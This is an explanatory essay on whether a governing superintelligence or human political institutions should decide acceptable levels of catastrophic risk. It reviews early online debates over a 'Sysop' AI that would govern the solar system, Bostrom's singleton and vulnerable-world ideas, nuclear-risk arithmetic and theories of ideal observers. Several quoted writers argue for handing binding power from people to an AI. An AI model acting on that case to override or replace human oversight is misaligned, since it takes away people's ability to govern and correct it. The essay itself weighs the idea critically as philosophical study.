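# Who Should Decide How Much Risk Is Acceptable: A Governing Superintelligence or Human Political Institutions?

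## The question and the first proposals for a governing AI

Some public decisions bring a benefit but also a small chance of catastrophe. A government that keeps tactical nuclear weapons (weapons for use on or near a battlefield, usually of shorter range and often of lower yield than strategic ones) hopes to deter an invasion, but it accepts some chance of theft, accident or a local war that turns nuclear. Whoever makes such a decision sets, openly or by default, the largest chance of disaster that the society will run. At present, people make these binding decisions through the human political process, which includes elections, legislatures, regulators, courts and intergovernmental bodies such as the United Nations. Around 2000, a small circle of writers on future technology began to discuss an alternative, a governing superintelligence. This is an AI that is far more capable than any human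 or human group and that makes and enforces binding decisions for a society or the world. A deliberate transfer of governing power from people to AI is called a handover, and people were debating the idea again in 2026.

A risk is acceptable when a decider is justified in taking it, given the benefit and the alternatives. Risk tolerance is how large a chance of harm a person or group is willing to accept for a given benefit. People can tolerate risks that are not acceptable, as drunk drivers do. Risk attitude is the weight a decider gives to bad outcomes beyond their probability and severity, so two people who agree on every fact can still differ in how cautious they are. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others, as distinct from skill at making them.

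People often confuse three questions about these decisions: how large the risk is, how much of it is acceptable, and who may decide. The Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, helps to distinguish them. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had raised the possibility that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) reports that the alleged estimate before the test was three in a million, and that later calculations showed ignition was impossible. Physicists could therefore determine the size of the risk by calculation.

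Suppose, though, that everyone in 1945 had accepted the figure of three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive, the expected loss (the average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) was roughly 7,000 deaths, leaving out all later generations. Some people would have thought the risk worth taking to end the war sooner, and others would have refused any such chance of killing everyone. A decider who goes by expected value alone would work out the chance of catastrophe at which testing and not testing have equal expected value, called the break-even probability, and cancel the test if the risk were higher. None of this explains why a handful of officials and scientists had the right to choose for everyone else, most of whom had never heard of the bomb.

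### The 1997 dispute over "nuclear anarchy"

People on these forums argued about governments before anyone proposed a governing AI. The Extropians list was a mailing list for enthusiasts of life extension, nanotechnology and AI, many of them libertarians. On 6 January 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, started a thread there titled *POLITICS: Avoiding nuclear anarchy* (Bostrom, 1997). He began with a recent book by Harvard researchers who ranked nuclear proliferation as the greatest threat to American national security. The researchers worried most about plutonium, uranium and weapons scientists leaking out of the former Soviet Union.

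Bostrom's own proposal was a reformed and stronger United Nations, which seemed to him at first sight the best body to supervise very dangerous technologies (quoted in Finney, 1997). He expected the list to hate the idea. The alternative he could see was for the United States to police the world, which raised problems of moral authority and money. In his reply, Hal Finney was sympathetic but uneasy. He wanted a free world, and he did not want his children "melting down into gray goo", the list's shorthand for runaway self-copying machines that consume everything. Yet he saw no guarantee that any organisation would handle such technologies honestly or safely (quoted in Lorrey, 1997).

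Also on 6 January, another member, Mark Grant (1997), objected that using force to stop a technology mostly gives people a false sense of security and keeps them from building realistic defences. Bostrom replied on 8 January 1997 that this sounded "a little too defeatist", because even a ban that eventually fails buys time to think about what could go wrong.

Grant also objected to governments enforcing the ban. They had killed far more people that century than private murderers had, usually their own citizens, so on 8 January Grant (1997) called them "the very last people" to allow near these technologies. He asked whether Russia should have nanotechnology and the Chechens not. Russia would be more tempted to use nanotechnology than nuclear weapons, because a targeted nanotechnology attack would spare the cities it wanted to control and a nuclear strike would destroy them. No one had an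 army large enough to enforce a ban on Russia. Bostrom (1997) replied on 16 January that he would not authorise any government that wages aggressive war, and he accepted that this ruled out many of them. Four days later, a further reply to Grant (1997) defended the UN as one of the more trustworthy powers and, of those, the most likely to win support across many nations and cultures.

Grant's tally of deaths is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments held nearly all of the century's means of mass killing, and the record cannot show how private owners would have behaved with the same weapons. In August 1997, in a later thread on the list, *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?*, one participant attacked the idea that everyone has a right to a personal nuclear weapon. The participant reasoned that if each weapon kills *k* people and a fraction *f* of owners would use theirs, the deaths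 per head of population come to *f* × *k*. Since *k* is more than a million and *f* is probably more than one in a million, the product exceeds one and everybody dies. Another participant answered that for every maniac, a million other people would be working on defences. That reply depends on a defence that works, and Yudkowsky observed in 2001 that no existing shield would survive a direct hit from a nuclear weapon.

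In another message of 8 January, Bostrom (1997) told Finney that he valued lowering the risk of gray goo more than he valued absolute liberty. That is a statement about how much risk is acceptable, while Grant was mostly talking about who may decide. A person could agree with both of them, believing that the danger is too great to leave alone and that no existing government is fit to contain it. That person would have a reason to look for a decider that is not human.

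### Engineers, voters and a nuclear strike

By September 2000 the dangerous technology under discussion was AI itself. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, said that he would "literally nuke" an individual AI facility if it posed a convincing threat, and that this should be standard procedure for dangers on the scale of Armageddon. Yudkowsky (2000) replied on 29 September in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, asking whether Leitl was so sure that he knew better than the people who had built the system. He also argued that there is a case for voting and laws in repeated social dealings, since democracy is the only known way for humans to live together. But he thought a one-time engineering decision should go to the engineer, because more politics and more coercion make a good outcome less likely.

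The economist Robin Hanson replied within hours in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* (Hanson, 2000). A week earlier, Yudkowsky had distrusted the "EarthWeb", an imagined network in which the public, betting markets and improving software would reach decisions together, because it could make stupid mistakes when emotions ran high. Now he was asking people to trust AI researchers because scientists are mostly benevolent. Hanson pointed out that if the public really believed scientists knew better, nobody would bet against them and they would run the EarthWeb anyway. Since the public did not believe this, Yudkowsky, in Hanson's view, preferred to impose on people a choice they would not make for themselves.

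In his rejoinder Yudkowsky (2000), in the same thread, denied wanting scientists to run anything, any more than democracy or an EarthWeb. He guessed that about 80 per cent of AI scientists had benevolent intentions, against 70 per cent of people on the street, which is hardly a case for rule by experts. His point was that "Building a Friendly AI isn't 'running' anything". (A Friendly AI, in his vocabulary, is one that benefits people and does not harm them.)

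This distinction is hard to maintain once the AI governs. Building the AI may be a single act, but it then settles the repeated social questions for which Yudkowsky himself thought voting and laws had a rationale. He did not think people could be given that job in any case. In another message of September 2000, he wrote that control over matter was too much power for any group of humans, including the whole population of the planet, because even benevolent humans "are just not that smart". Yudkowsky (2003) added in May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about the effects of superhuman intelligence, that there is "no divine right of democracy". Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who wanted government regulation of AI, took this as contempt for the democratic process, which his *SIAI critique* traced to contempt for the general public.

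### The Sysop Scenario

The fullest early proposal for a governing AI is in *Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky published in June 2001 through the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The proposal begins with a "Transition Guide", a Friendly AI well above human intelligence that must decide how much power to acquire and what to do with it. Yudkowsky thought the Guide would probably choose to become a "Sysop" (system operator). It would first develop nanotechnology by the fastest route, then turn itself into a single underlying operating system for the solar system, and later for all of human space. Every living person could choose to upload their mind to a computer and take a six-billionth share of the solar system, or to stay on Earth.

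The Sysop would not manage daily life. People could do anything they liked with the matter they owned, but an attempt to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would fail with something like an "illegal operation" error. Communities could run their own rules on top of the underlying system. Even an Earth reserved for people who refused the new technology would have a Sysop in the background, unobtrusive if all went well, to stop anyone there from building a mind on a home computer in order to torment it.

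Yudkowsky argued for having only one governing AI by considering what would happen without it. He based the alternative on Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as software in many independent "polises". He asked whether attack or defence would win at the limit of technology, and thought either could.

If attack is stronger than defence, creating many independent superintelligences is like drawing cards from a deck. Most are good, a few are evil but keep to themselves, and eventually one is an aggressor that overruns everyone without impregnable defences. Suppose each new superintelligence has an independent 1 in 52 chance of being an aggressor. The chance of having met none is about 36 per cent after 52 of them and about 2 per cent after 200. If defence is stronger, a ruling class can seal off its own polis and torture trillions of victims, and nobody outside can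 break in to stop it. Yudkowsky called this a "hell polis". A Sysop underneath every community would block both the aggressor and the torturers.

The card argument depends on each new system being about as likely as the last to be an aggressor. If each new system faced stricter tests, or if earlier systems policed later ones, that chance could fall fast enough to keep the total danger small. Setting up a single authority also means drawing a card, but only one instead of many, and if that card is bad, nobody is left to resist.

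In August 2001 Brian Atkins, who spoke for the Singularity Institute, presented the choice more starkly on the Extropians list: "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?" Anders Sandberg (2001) quoted and rejected this passage in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, replying that "Stable states are dead states".

Yudkowsky listed several objections: no one entity can be trusted with power; it is unsafe to put all the eggs in one basket; it is morally unacceptable to implement any single underlying moral rule, including this one; and the frustration of people who hate Sysops might outweigh the frustration of people in hell polises. He classed all four as factual claims which, if true, would lead a Friendly AI to choose many independent civilisations instead, since he thought the right arrangement follows from moral premises plus facts. That description fits the objection about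 eggs in one basket but not the one about a single moral rule, which someone could hold while agreeing with Yudkowsky about every consequence. He declined to make the choice himself. In a December 2001 message, he wrote that the scenario was a prediction and that the first Friendly superintelligence would decide whether anyone needed a Sysop. He has since become much less optimistic. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post, recalls an early talk on the Sysop and contrasts its optimism with his present call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

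### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) later defined a more general concept, the singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A Sysop, a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would all be singletons, so the concept leaves open whether people or an AI should govern. A singleton also need not be uniform inside, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could choose its goals.

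The case for a singleton is that it can solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that separate powers may be unable to solve. The case against it is that no other states would exist to check a bad singleton. When one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform. A bad singleton might also last for ever if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. Bostrom described the League of Nations and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, each a product of a world war. The United Nations is not a singleton by his definition because it cannot overrule the major powers.

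### How much risk would the Sysop allow?

A laser aimed at a house is an easy case, because the harm is intended and close to certain. In most activities that endanger other people, the harm is unintended and uncertain. A reactor, for example, might have a one in a million chance each year of poisoning the neighbours. If a Sysop forbade every action with any chance of involuntary harm, it would forbid nearly everything. To permit some risk, it would need a maximum acceptable probability, which the rule against coercion does not specify.

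Yudkowsky insisted on comparing risks by size. He warned that people who find all existential risks equally unacceptable may prefer a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk, with a supposed 5 per cent chance of escaping risk altogether, to the certainty of facing a 20 per cent risk. The first option carries an 85.5 per cent chance of disaster, so preferring it is a mistake. But in this example both options threaten the same loss, and neither offers a separate benefit to weigh against it. The reactor also produces electricity, and people can value that electricity differently without making an arithmetical mistake.

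Jeff Bone came close to this point in *Re: Sysop yet again* (Bone, 2001), posted to SL4 on 7 December 2001 during an argument with Atkins. He recalled an actuary's estimate that people freed from disease, old age and deliberate violence would still live only about 600 years on average, because of accidents. He therefore called it "quixotic" to build an agent with the goal of eliminating all involuntary risk. He thought reducing risk within a limited scope was more sensible, but it meant trading safety against liberty, and "safe", he wrote, "is a subjective value judgement". Atkins thought it well worth preventing 99.999 per cent of bad things, or even 10 per cent. Bone did not object to that aim, but he doubted that everyone could agree on what the "most perfect universe" was.

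Atkins suggested that when the Sysop could not guarantee safety, it would tell the people affected and let them decide what to do. That is a good answer for a mountaineer. But Bone's list of dangers included a particle accelerator experiment that triggers the collapse of the vacuum and destroys everything. If half the population wants the experiment and the other half does not, informing them all does not resolve their disagreement. One limit has to apply to everybody, because the accelerator either runs or stays off.

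## Writing down the risk decision: two cases with tactical nuclear weapons

Before people can argue about a limit like that, somebody has to write down the options, the possible results of each, and how likely and how bad those results are. Two cases with tactical nuclear weapons show how to do this. In the first, a government at war decides whether to use one. In the second, a society decides whether to let thousands of people or groups keep them. The numbers in both cases are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

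### The arsenals in 2026

The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads of all kinds in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Russia has the most tactical weapons, which officials also call non-strategic or theatre weapons. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 1,794, and US Strategic Command gave a figure of "up to 2,000" in March 2026. That is about ten times the American number, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

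Kristensen and colleagues have limited confidence in their own estimate. Nearly every Russian launcher for these weapons can also fire conventional warheads, so nobody can count the nuclear warheads by counting launchers. Kristensen and colleagues warn that reports tend to repeat one another's figures, many of which come from the US military, and that the military prefers worst-case estimates. Five years earlier, Strategic Command had predicted that Russia's tactical arsenal would grow significantly, but it has not.

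Russia appears to keep its tactical warheads in central depots, apart from their launchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* notes that President Vladimir Putin has said some are now in Belarus. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 version required a threat to the existence of the state. It is therefore realistic to start with a government that is losing a conventional war.

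### Case 1: whether to strike

Suppose that every life counts the same and that such a government is deciding whether to launch a nuclear strike. If it refrains, 100,000 more people will die before the fighting ends. If it strikes and the war stays limited, the war will end quickly and 20,000 people will die. If the strike sets off a large nuclear exchange, 90 million people will die.

Let *p* be the chance that the strike escalates. The expected number of deaths from striking is

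20,000 × (1 − *p*) + 90,000,000 × *p*.

The two options are equal when this comes to 100,000, so the break-even probability is *p* = 80,000 ÷ 89,980,000, or about 0.089 per cent (1 in 1,125). Here 80,000 is the number of lives that a limited strike would save, and 89,980,000 is the number of further deaths that escalation would cause.

If the chance of escalation is 5 per cent, the strike would cause about 4.5 million expected deaths, 45 times as many as refraining. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the strike would cause about 29,000, and a government that considers only expected deaths would strike. A more risk-averse government might still refuse. Two advisers could therefore agree on every death toll and care equally about every victim, but give opposite advice because they disagree about *p*.

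The break-even probability is useful because people can calculate it without knowing *p*. Anyone who recommends the strike on these grounds has to defend the claim that its chance of escalating is below 1 in 1,125. There is no record to check that claim against, because no war has been fought in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

The death tolls are also uncertain. The figure of 90 million deaths resembles a published estimate that counts injuries as well as deaths. In *Plan A*, a simulation by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a war between the United States and Russia kills or injures more than 90 million people within a few hours. The Washington Examiner's *Doomsday scenario* gives the breakdown as 34.1 million dead and 57.4 million injured, excluding deaths from fallout. With 34.1 million deaths instead of 90 million, the break-even probability rises to about 1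 in 426.

Counting deaths from famine would instead lower the break-even probability. *Nuclear Famine* (2022), from International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), describes a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. The explosions would kill 27 million people directly, and soot in the atmosphere would ruin harvests and starve another 260 million by the end of the second year. If escalation in case 1 killed 287 million people in total, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 3,590.

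### Published estimates of escalation

Governments act on estimates of nuclear risk. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account of an American intelligence assessment from autumn 2022. The assessment gave a 50 per cent chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. In early 2025 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, partly explained American reluctance to send Ukraine long-range weapons by saying that even a rise in the possibility of nuclear use "from 5 to 15 per cent" was extremely serious. Both figures concern the first use of a weapon, whereas Case 1 requires an estimate of the chance of escalation after that.

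The Swift Centre's *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon* gives estimates of both, made in autumn 2022 by a group of forecasters with strong track records. They gave a 4 per cent chance of a hostile nuclear detonation in Europe by the end of April 2023. If Russia did use a weapon, they put the chance of an American nuclear strike on Russia within 90 days at 11 per cent, and the chance of a US–Russian nuclear war that killed at least a million people at 5 per cent. Individual forecasts for such a war ranged from 0.25 to 10 per cent.

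A government considering a strike needs the 5 per cent figure. Multiplying 4 per cent by 5 per cent gives a 0.2 per cent risk of nuclear war, which is the risk for an onlooker who does not know whether anyone will strike. That figure is 25 times too low for the government deciding whether to strike.

All the individual forecasts are above the break-even probability of 0.089 per cent, but they concern a war that kills at least 1 million people, not 90 million. If escalation killed exactly 1 million, the break-even probability would be 8.2 per cent, so at a 5 per cent risk the strike would have the lower expected toll. At that same risk, refraining has the lower expected toll if an escalated war would kill more than about 1.6 million people on average. A nuclear war between Russia and the United States would very probably kill more than that, so these forecasts count against the strike.

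Other experts disagree far more widely. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops on American crises with North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six experts took part, including forecasters, nuclear specialists and country specialists. Each workshop used four imaginary crises, set in 2029, that began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance of each further step of escalation, from 100 more deaths to a nuclear attack on an American state. In one of the China crises, their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by a factor of 10²⁰.

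Some of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. A person who gives each step a 10 per cent chance arrives at 1 in 100,000 for all-out war, while one who gives each step a 1 per cent chance arrives at 1 in 10 billion. The participants' field of expertise made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was.

In about two-thirds of cases, the participants' numbers implied that a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first regional use and least likely to become all-out. This optimistic ranking is compatible with a high risk of all-out war. For example, it fits someone who gives a 60 per cent chance to a war that ends before American nuclear use, 30 per cent to one that ends after it and 10 per cent to all-out war. That 10 per cent is more than 100 times the break-even probability in case 1.

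War games about Taiwan have also had mixed results. Cancian and Heginbotham ran the same game 15 times for *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* and found that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when a Chinese invasion was close to defeat. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that three of the runs ended with the two countries annihilating each other. After two exercises, the think tank CNAS (2024) concluded that the two sides might go on exchanging tactical strikes without a general nuclear war. The Heritage Foundation (2026), after another exercise, concluded that they could keep escalation below a large strategic exchange.

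Three runs out of 15 do not establish a 20 per cent probability, since the players risked nothing and the sample is tiny. The more hopeful findings also do little to support a strike. They indicate that a nuclear war could stay limited, but the strike in case 1 makes sense only if more than 99.9 per cent of such wars would stay limited.

In a survey by the Open Nuclear Network (2024), 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. These estimates cover every route to a nuclear catastrophe over two decades, so neither can serve as *p* in case 1.

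### Case 2: who may keep one

Now suppose that a society lets 10,000 people or groups keep one tactical nuclear weapon each for their own protection. Each holder has a one-in-a-million chance per year of a detonation, whether through malice, theft or accident. Over a century that makes a million holder-years, and the chance of getting through all of them safely is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 37 per cent.

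The chance of at least one detonation is therefore about 63 per cent, and the expected number is one. With only 100 holders, the chance of a detonation in a century would be about 1 per cent. With 10,000 holders who were each ten times safer, it would be about 10 per cent. The calculation assumes that detonations are independent, but a civil war or a fault in a common type of lock could set off several weapons together. That would make a century without any detonation more likely, but centuries with detonations would have more of them.

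Suppose also that each detonation kills 100,000 people. The policy then kills 1,000 people a year in expectation, and it avoids a net loss of life only if the weapons save at least as many, perhaps by deterring invaders. Each holder can truthfully say that their own weapon is very unlikely ever to go off. But the total risk depends on how many holders there are, which no single holder controls, so somebody has to set that number for everyone.

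### "Easy nukes" and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagined a world where far more people could hold nuclear weapons. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, but the energy itself is cheap. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that electricity with the same energy as a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000.

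Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty, and he calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". In a world of 8 billion, there would be at least 8,000 of them, and if each destroyed a city, civilisation would not survive. The argument has the same structure as the one about personal nuclear weapons on the Extropians list in 1997, but Bostrom built a general hypothesis on it.

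Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

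If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, Bostrom argues, a general solution needs much stronger policing and global governance. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software monitors the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious activity. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of the world's output. He also mentions the cruder measure of locking up anyone who appears to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. At that threshold, the state could imprison about a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support this after a few cities had been destroyed.

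Watching individuals would reduce the danger in case 2 but do little in case 1, where a government has its own reasons to strike. Bostrom's solution to that kind of danger is a global authority able to make every state disarm. A Sysop would both watch individuals and make states disarm.

The main objection to such policing is that an organisation able to stop every bomber could also stop every dissident. Bostrom acknowledges this and warns, as he did in his work on singletons, that people might never be able to replace a bad world government. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

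The decision has to weigh both dangers. Suppose that a permanent tyranny would be half as bad as devastation. Then policing is worth having only if it lowers the chance of devastation by more than half as much as it raises the chance of tyranny. The reduction has to be somewhat larger still to make up for the lost privacy, which is certain. Nobody has good estimates of either chance.

Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do increasing harm, and warned that "bad cases make bad law". Nielsen describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technologies that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear. Bostrom's best reply is that a surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might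 give only hours or days of warning. This is a reason not to wait for proof, but a system on standby can fall into the wrong hands, so building it early also brings the danger of tyranny forward.

### Which inputs are facts and which are values

Once the two decisions are on paper, it is easier to see which disagreements evidence could settle.

| Subject | Factual questions | Evaluative questions |
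|---|---|---|
| Death tolls | How many people would each outcome kill, and when? | Do soldiers, civilians, enemies and fellow citizens count equally? |
| Escalation | How likely is a larger war after a strike, and how likely without one? | Does a catastrophe deserve more weight than its expected deaths? |
| Possession | How often would weapons go off, and how many attacks would they deter? | How much is the freedom to own one worth? |
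| Policing | Would it stop attacks, and how likely is it to become a tyranny? | How many innocent people may the state imprison to stop one plotter? |
| The future | How would the decision change later risks? | How much do people who do not yet exist count? |

Better evidence about Russian command procedures could change someone's estimate of *p*, but it could not settle whether an enemy civilian counts as much as one of their own soldiers. The two columns are easy to mix up, because a person who calls the risk of a strike "unacceptable" may mean either that escalation is likely or that no government should take even a small chance of it.

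### What a count of deaths leaves out

In case 1 the government itself kills the 20,000 people who die in a limited strike. If many of them are civilians, someone who believes that governments must not kill civilians to save others will object to the strike however many lives it saves. We can check whether this is the real objection by supposing that there is no chance of escalation. The strike then saves 80,000 lives, and anyone who still opposes it has a reason other than the risk of a wider war.

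The calculation also leaves out the norm against nuclear use. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a successful strike might encourage others. A longer calculation could include the resulting deaths in later wars. The Swift Centre's forecasters gave a 13 per cent chance that a state other than Russia would use a nuclear weapon by 2033 if Russia used one first, compared with 1 per cent otherwise. However, their forecast of an American strike on Russia probably accounts for most of the difference, so it is weak evidence of how other states would behave in later conflicts. Some people also value the norm for its own sake, which no forecast of deaths includes.

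Future generations are absent too. A war that killed 90 million people would kill about 1 per cent of humanity, and most of the others could rebuild. Extinction would also prevent all future lives. If a strike has even a tiny chance of leading to extinction, someone who gives those future lives full weight will set a limit much lower than 1 in 1,125. The limit would barely change for someone who counts only the living.

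### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to leave out an alternative. The usual sign is a choice between two options, one of which is plainly terrible. Suppose the government in case 1 could also launch a conventional attack that ends the war with 60,000 deaths and no risk of nuclear escalation. It must now compare the strike with 60,000 deaths instead of 100,000, which halves the break-even probability to about 1 in 2,250. In case 2, the alternatives to 10,000 private weapons include having none and having 100 better-guarded ones.

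A related mistake is to attach a risk of nuclear war to only one option. A government that refrains may still end up in a nuclear war, so the right comparison is between the two risks. With the death tolls in case 1, the strike has the lower expected toll only if it carries a risk less than about 0.09 percentage points higher than refraining would.

People also choose a probability to fit a conclusion they have already reached. One sign is that they estimate the probability only after the break-even point has been worked out, and their estimate falls on the side that supports their conclusion. Another is that their estimate of the danger changes when only the benefits have changed. The Carnegie Endowment guarded against some of this by having participants write down their numbers privately before each discussion. But when it asked them for ways to reduce the risk, their proposals had little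 connection with those numbers.

Very small probabilities deserve particular suspicion, because the analysis behind them may be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons (range 4 to 8). The bomb yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Suppose analysts in case 1 put the chance of escalation at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 2 per cent chance that their analysis is flawed and the true figure is 5 per cent. The overall chance of escalation is then about 1 in 900. The expected toll of the strike rises from 29,000 to about 119,000, which is more than the expected toll of not striking.

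## Would a sufficiently intelligent observer find the answer obvious?

The yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test surprised its designers because they misunderstood how lithium would behave, a mistake a better physicist would have avoided. Many disputes about risk similarly seem to arise because people lack facts, reason badly or favour themselves. The obviousness claim holds that these faults explain all disagreement about acceptable risk, so all minds without them would see the same right answer to any such decision.

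In 2001 Yudkowsky made a version of this claim, writing that the choice between a Sysop and many independent civilisations follows from "moral primitives plus facts". A moral primitive is a value that does not rest on any other. Earlier in the same work, he imagined a planet where the side of the road to drive on is a violently political issue. The Dexters want everyone to drive on the right, and the Sinisters want the left. Both call it a moral question, but both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side causes fewer. He said he had to invent the example because he could think of no interesting issue that people had argued entirely in utilitarian terms.

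Accident statistics can settle a dispute about which side of the road to drive on if both parties care only about reducing deaths. Suppose instead that driving on the right causes ten more deaths a year but shortens every journey. Both parties could accept these facts and still disagree about whether shorter journeys justify the extra deaths. Most decisions about risk involve trade-offs of this kind, so the answer would be obvious to every sufficiently intelligent observer only if faultless minds agreed about values as well as facts.

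### Would they agree about the facts?

The best reason to think so is a theorem the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same prior (the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence), see different evidence and update correctly. If their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means each person knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

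Suppose two advisers both start with a 10 per cent estimate that a strike would escalate. One sees evidence that is three times as likely if the enemy would escalate than if it would not, and moves to 25 per cent. The other sees separate evidence that is a third as likely if the enemy would escalate, and moves to about 3.6 per cent. When they announce these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so both advisers return to 10 per cent. Averaging their figures would give about 14 per cent.

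The general proof takes an average over all the situations compatible with what is common knowledge between the two advisers. If one adviser would say 25 per cent in every one of those situations, the average is 25 per cent, and if the other would say 3.6 per cent in every one, the average is 3.6 per cent. People with the same prior must calculate the same average, so the two figures cannot both be correct.

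The argument is weakest in assuming a shared prior. Suppose two advisers start at 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent, then pool evidence that triples the odds of escalation. They end at about 2.9 per cent and 0.03 per cent, on opposite sides of the break-even probability in case 1 (0.089 per cent), though neither has made a mistake in updating. A long record of similar events would usually bring their estimates together, but no such record exists for wars in which both sides use nuclear weapons. A superintelligence might learn much more than people can from indirect evidence, such as command procedures and past crises, which would narrow the gap. Some philosophers also believe that any body of evidence justifies exactly one set of probabilities. If they are right, faultless minds would share a prior, but nobody has been able to say what it is.

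Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees agreement but not truth, since two advisers can agree because they both believed the same forged report. It also covers only probabilities, so two people who think escalation is equally likely can still differ in their values or their attitudes to risk.

### Firth's ideal observer

In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth published a theory that defines a right act as one an ideal observer would approve of. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows all nonmoral facts, can perceive or imagine them all vividly, has no personal interest in the outcome, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth left out knowledge of moral facts because the definition would otherwise be circular, with "right" meaning "approved by someone who already knows what is right".

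An observer with these traits would lack the faults that, according to the obviousness claim, keep people from seeing the answer. The theory also gives people something to disagree about. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory by arguing that two people who disagree about an act are making rival claims about how the same observer would react, not just reporting their own feelings.

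But the theory gives one answer only if everyone who fits the description would react the same way, and nothing on Firth's list ensures this. Two people could be all-knowing, impartial, calm and consistent, and one could still find a 1 per cent chance of losing a city more dreadful than the other does. Both would be normal, since normal people vary in this respect.

We don't have to build two ideal observers to find out whether they could disagree. *Ideal disagreement* (2010), a blog post, contrasts them with two thermometers. If two real thermometers give different readings, at least one is faulty, but merely imagining different readings tells us nothing. Ideal observers have no faults, so if it is even possible for two of them to disagree, the theory gives no single answer.

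Other critics worry that people could never know what such an observer would think. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that people can predict a bat's behaviour without echolocation, and that they need to be reliable, not certain. Anyone can tell that an ideal observer would condemn torture. Nobody has a reason to think that the observer's view of a white lie depends on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, though it is possible. Kawall accepts that people will sometimes go wrong in complex cases, where they lack crucial facts. If he is right, most of what is obvious to an ideal observer is obvious to decent and well-informed people too. A superintelligence would help mainly with the complex cases, which are also where ideal observers seem most likely to differ.

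### Smith's convergence claim

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would end up wanting the same things. Such people, as described in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999), have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. They deliberate correctly, use their imagination, are not depressed or apathetic, and try to make their desires fit together. Smith's evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that people had settled disputes that once looked as hopeless as today's.

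Smith treated a preference for beer over wine as part of a person's circumstances, so that rational people could all agree that a beer drinker has reason to choose beer. Sobel answers that this works for tastes but not for ideals, a distinction he takes from Allan Gibbard. Someone who dislikes spinach is willing to eat it if they come to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty does not want to be cruel even if they come to enjoy it. Rational people would therefore have to share all their ideals and agree about which preferences are tastes.

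Caution can be a taste or an ideal. A mountaineer who accepts a 1 per cent chance of death usually treats this as a taste and does not mind if others stay at home. Someone who thinks no government should gamble with a city, however daring its citizens, holds an ideal.

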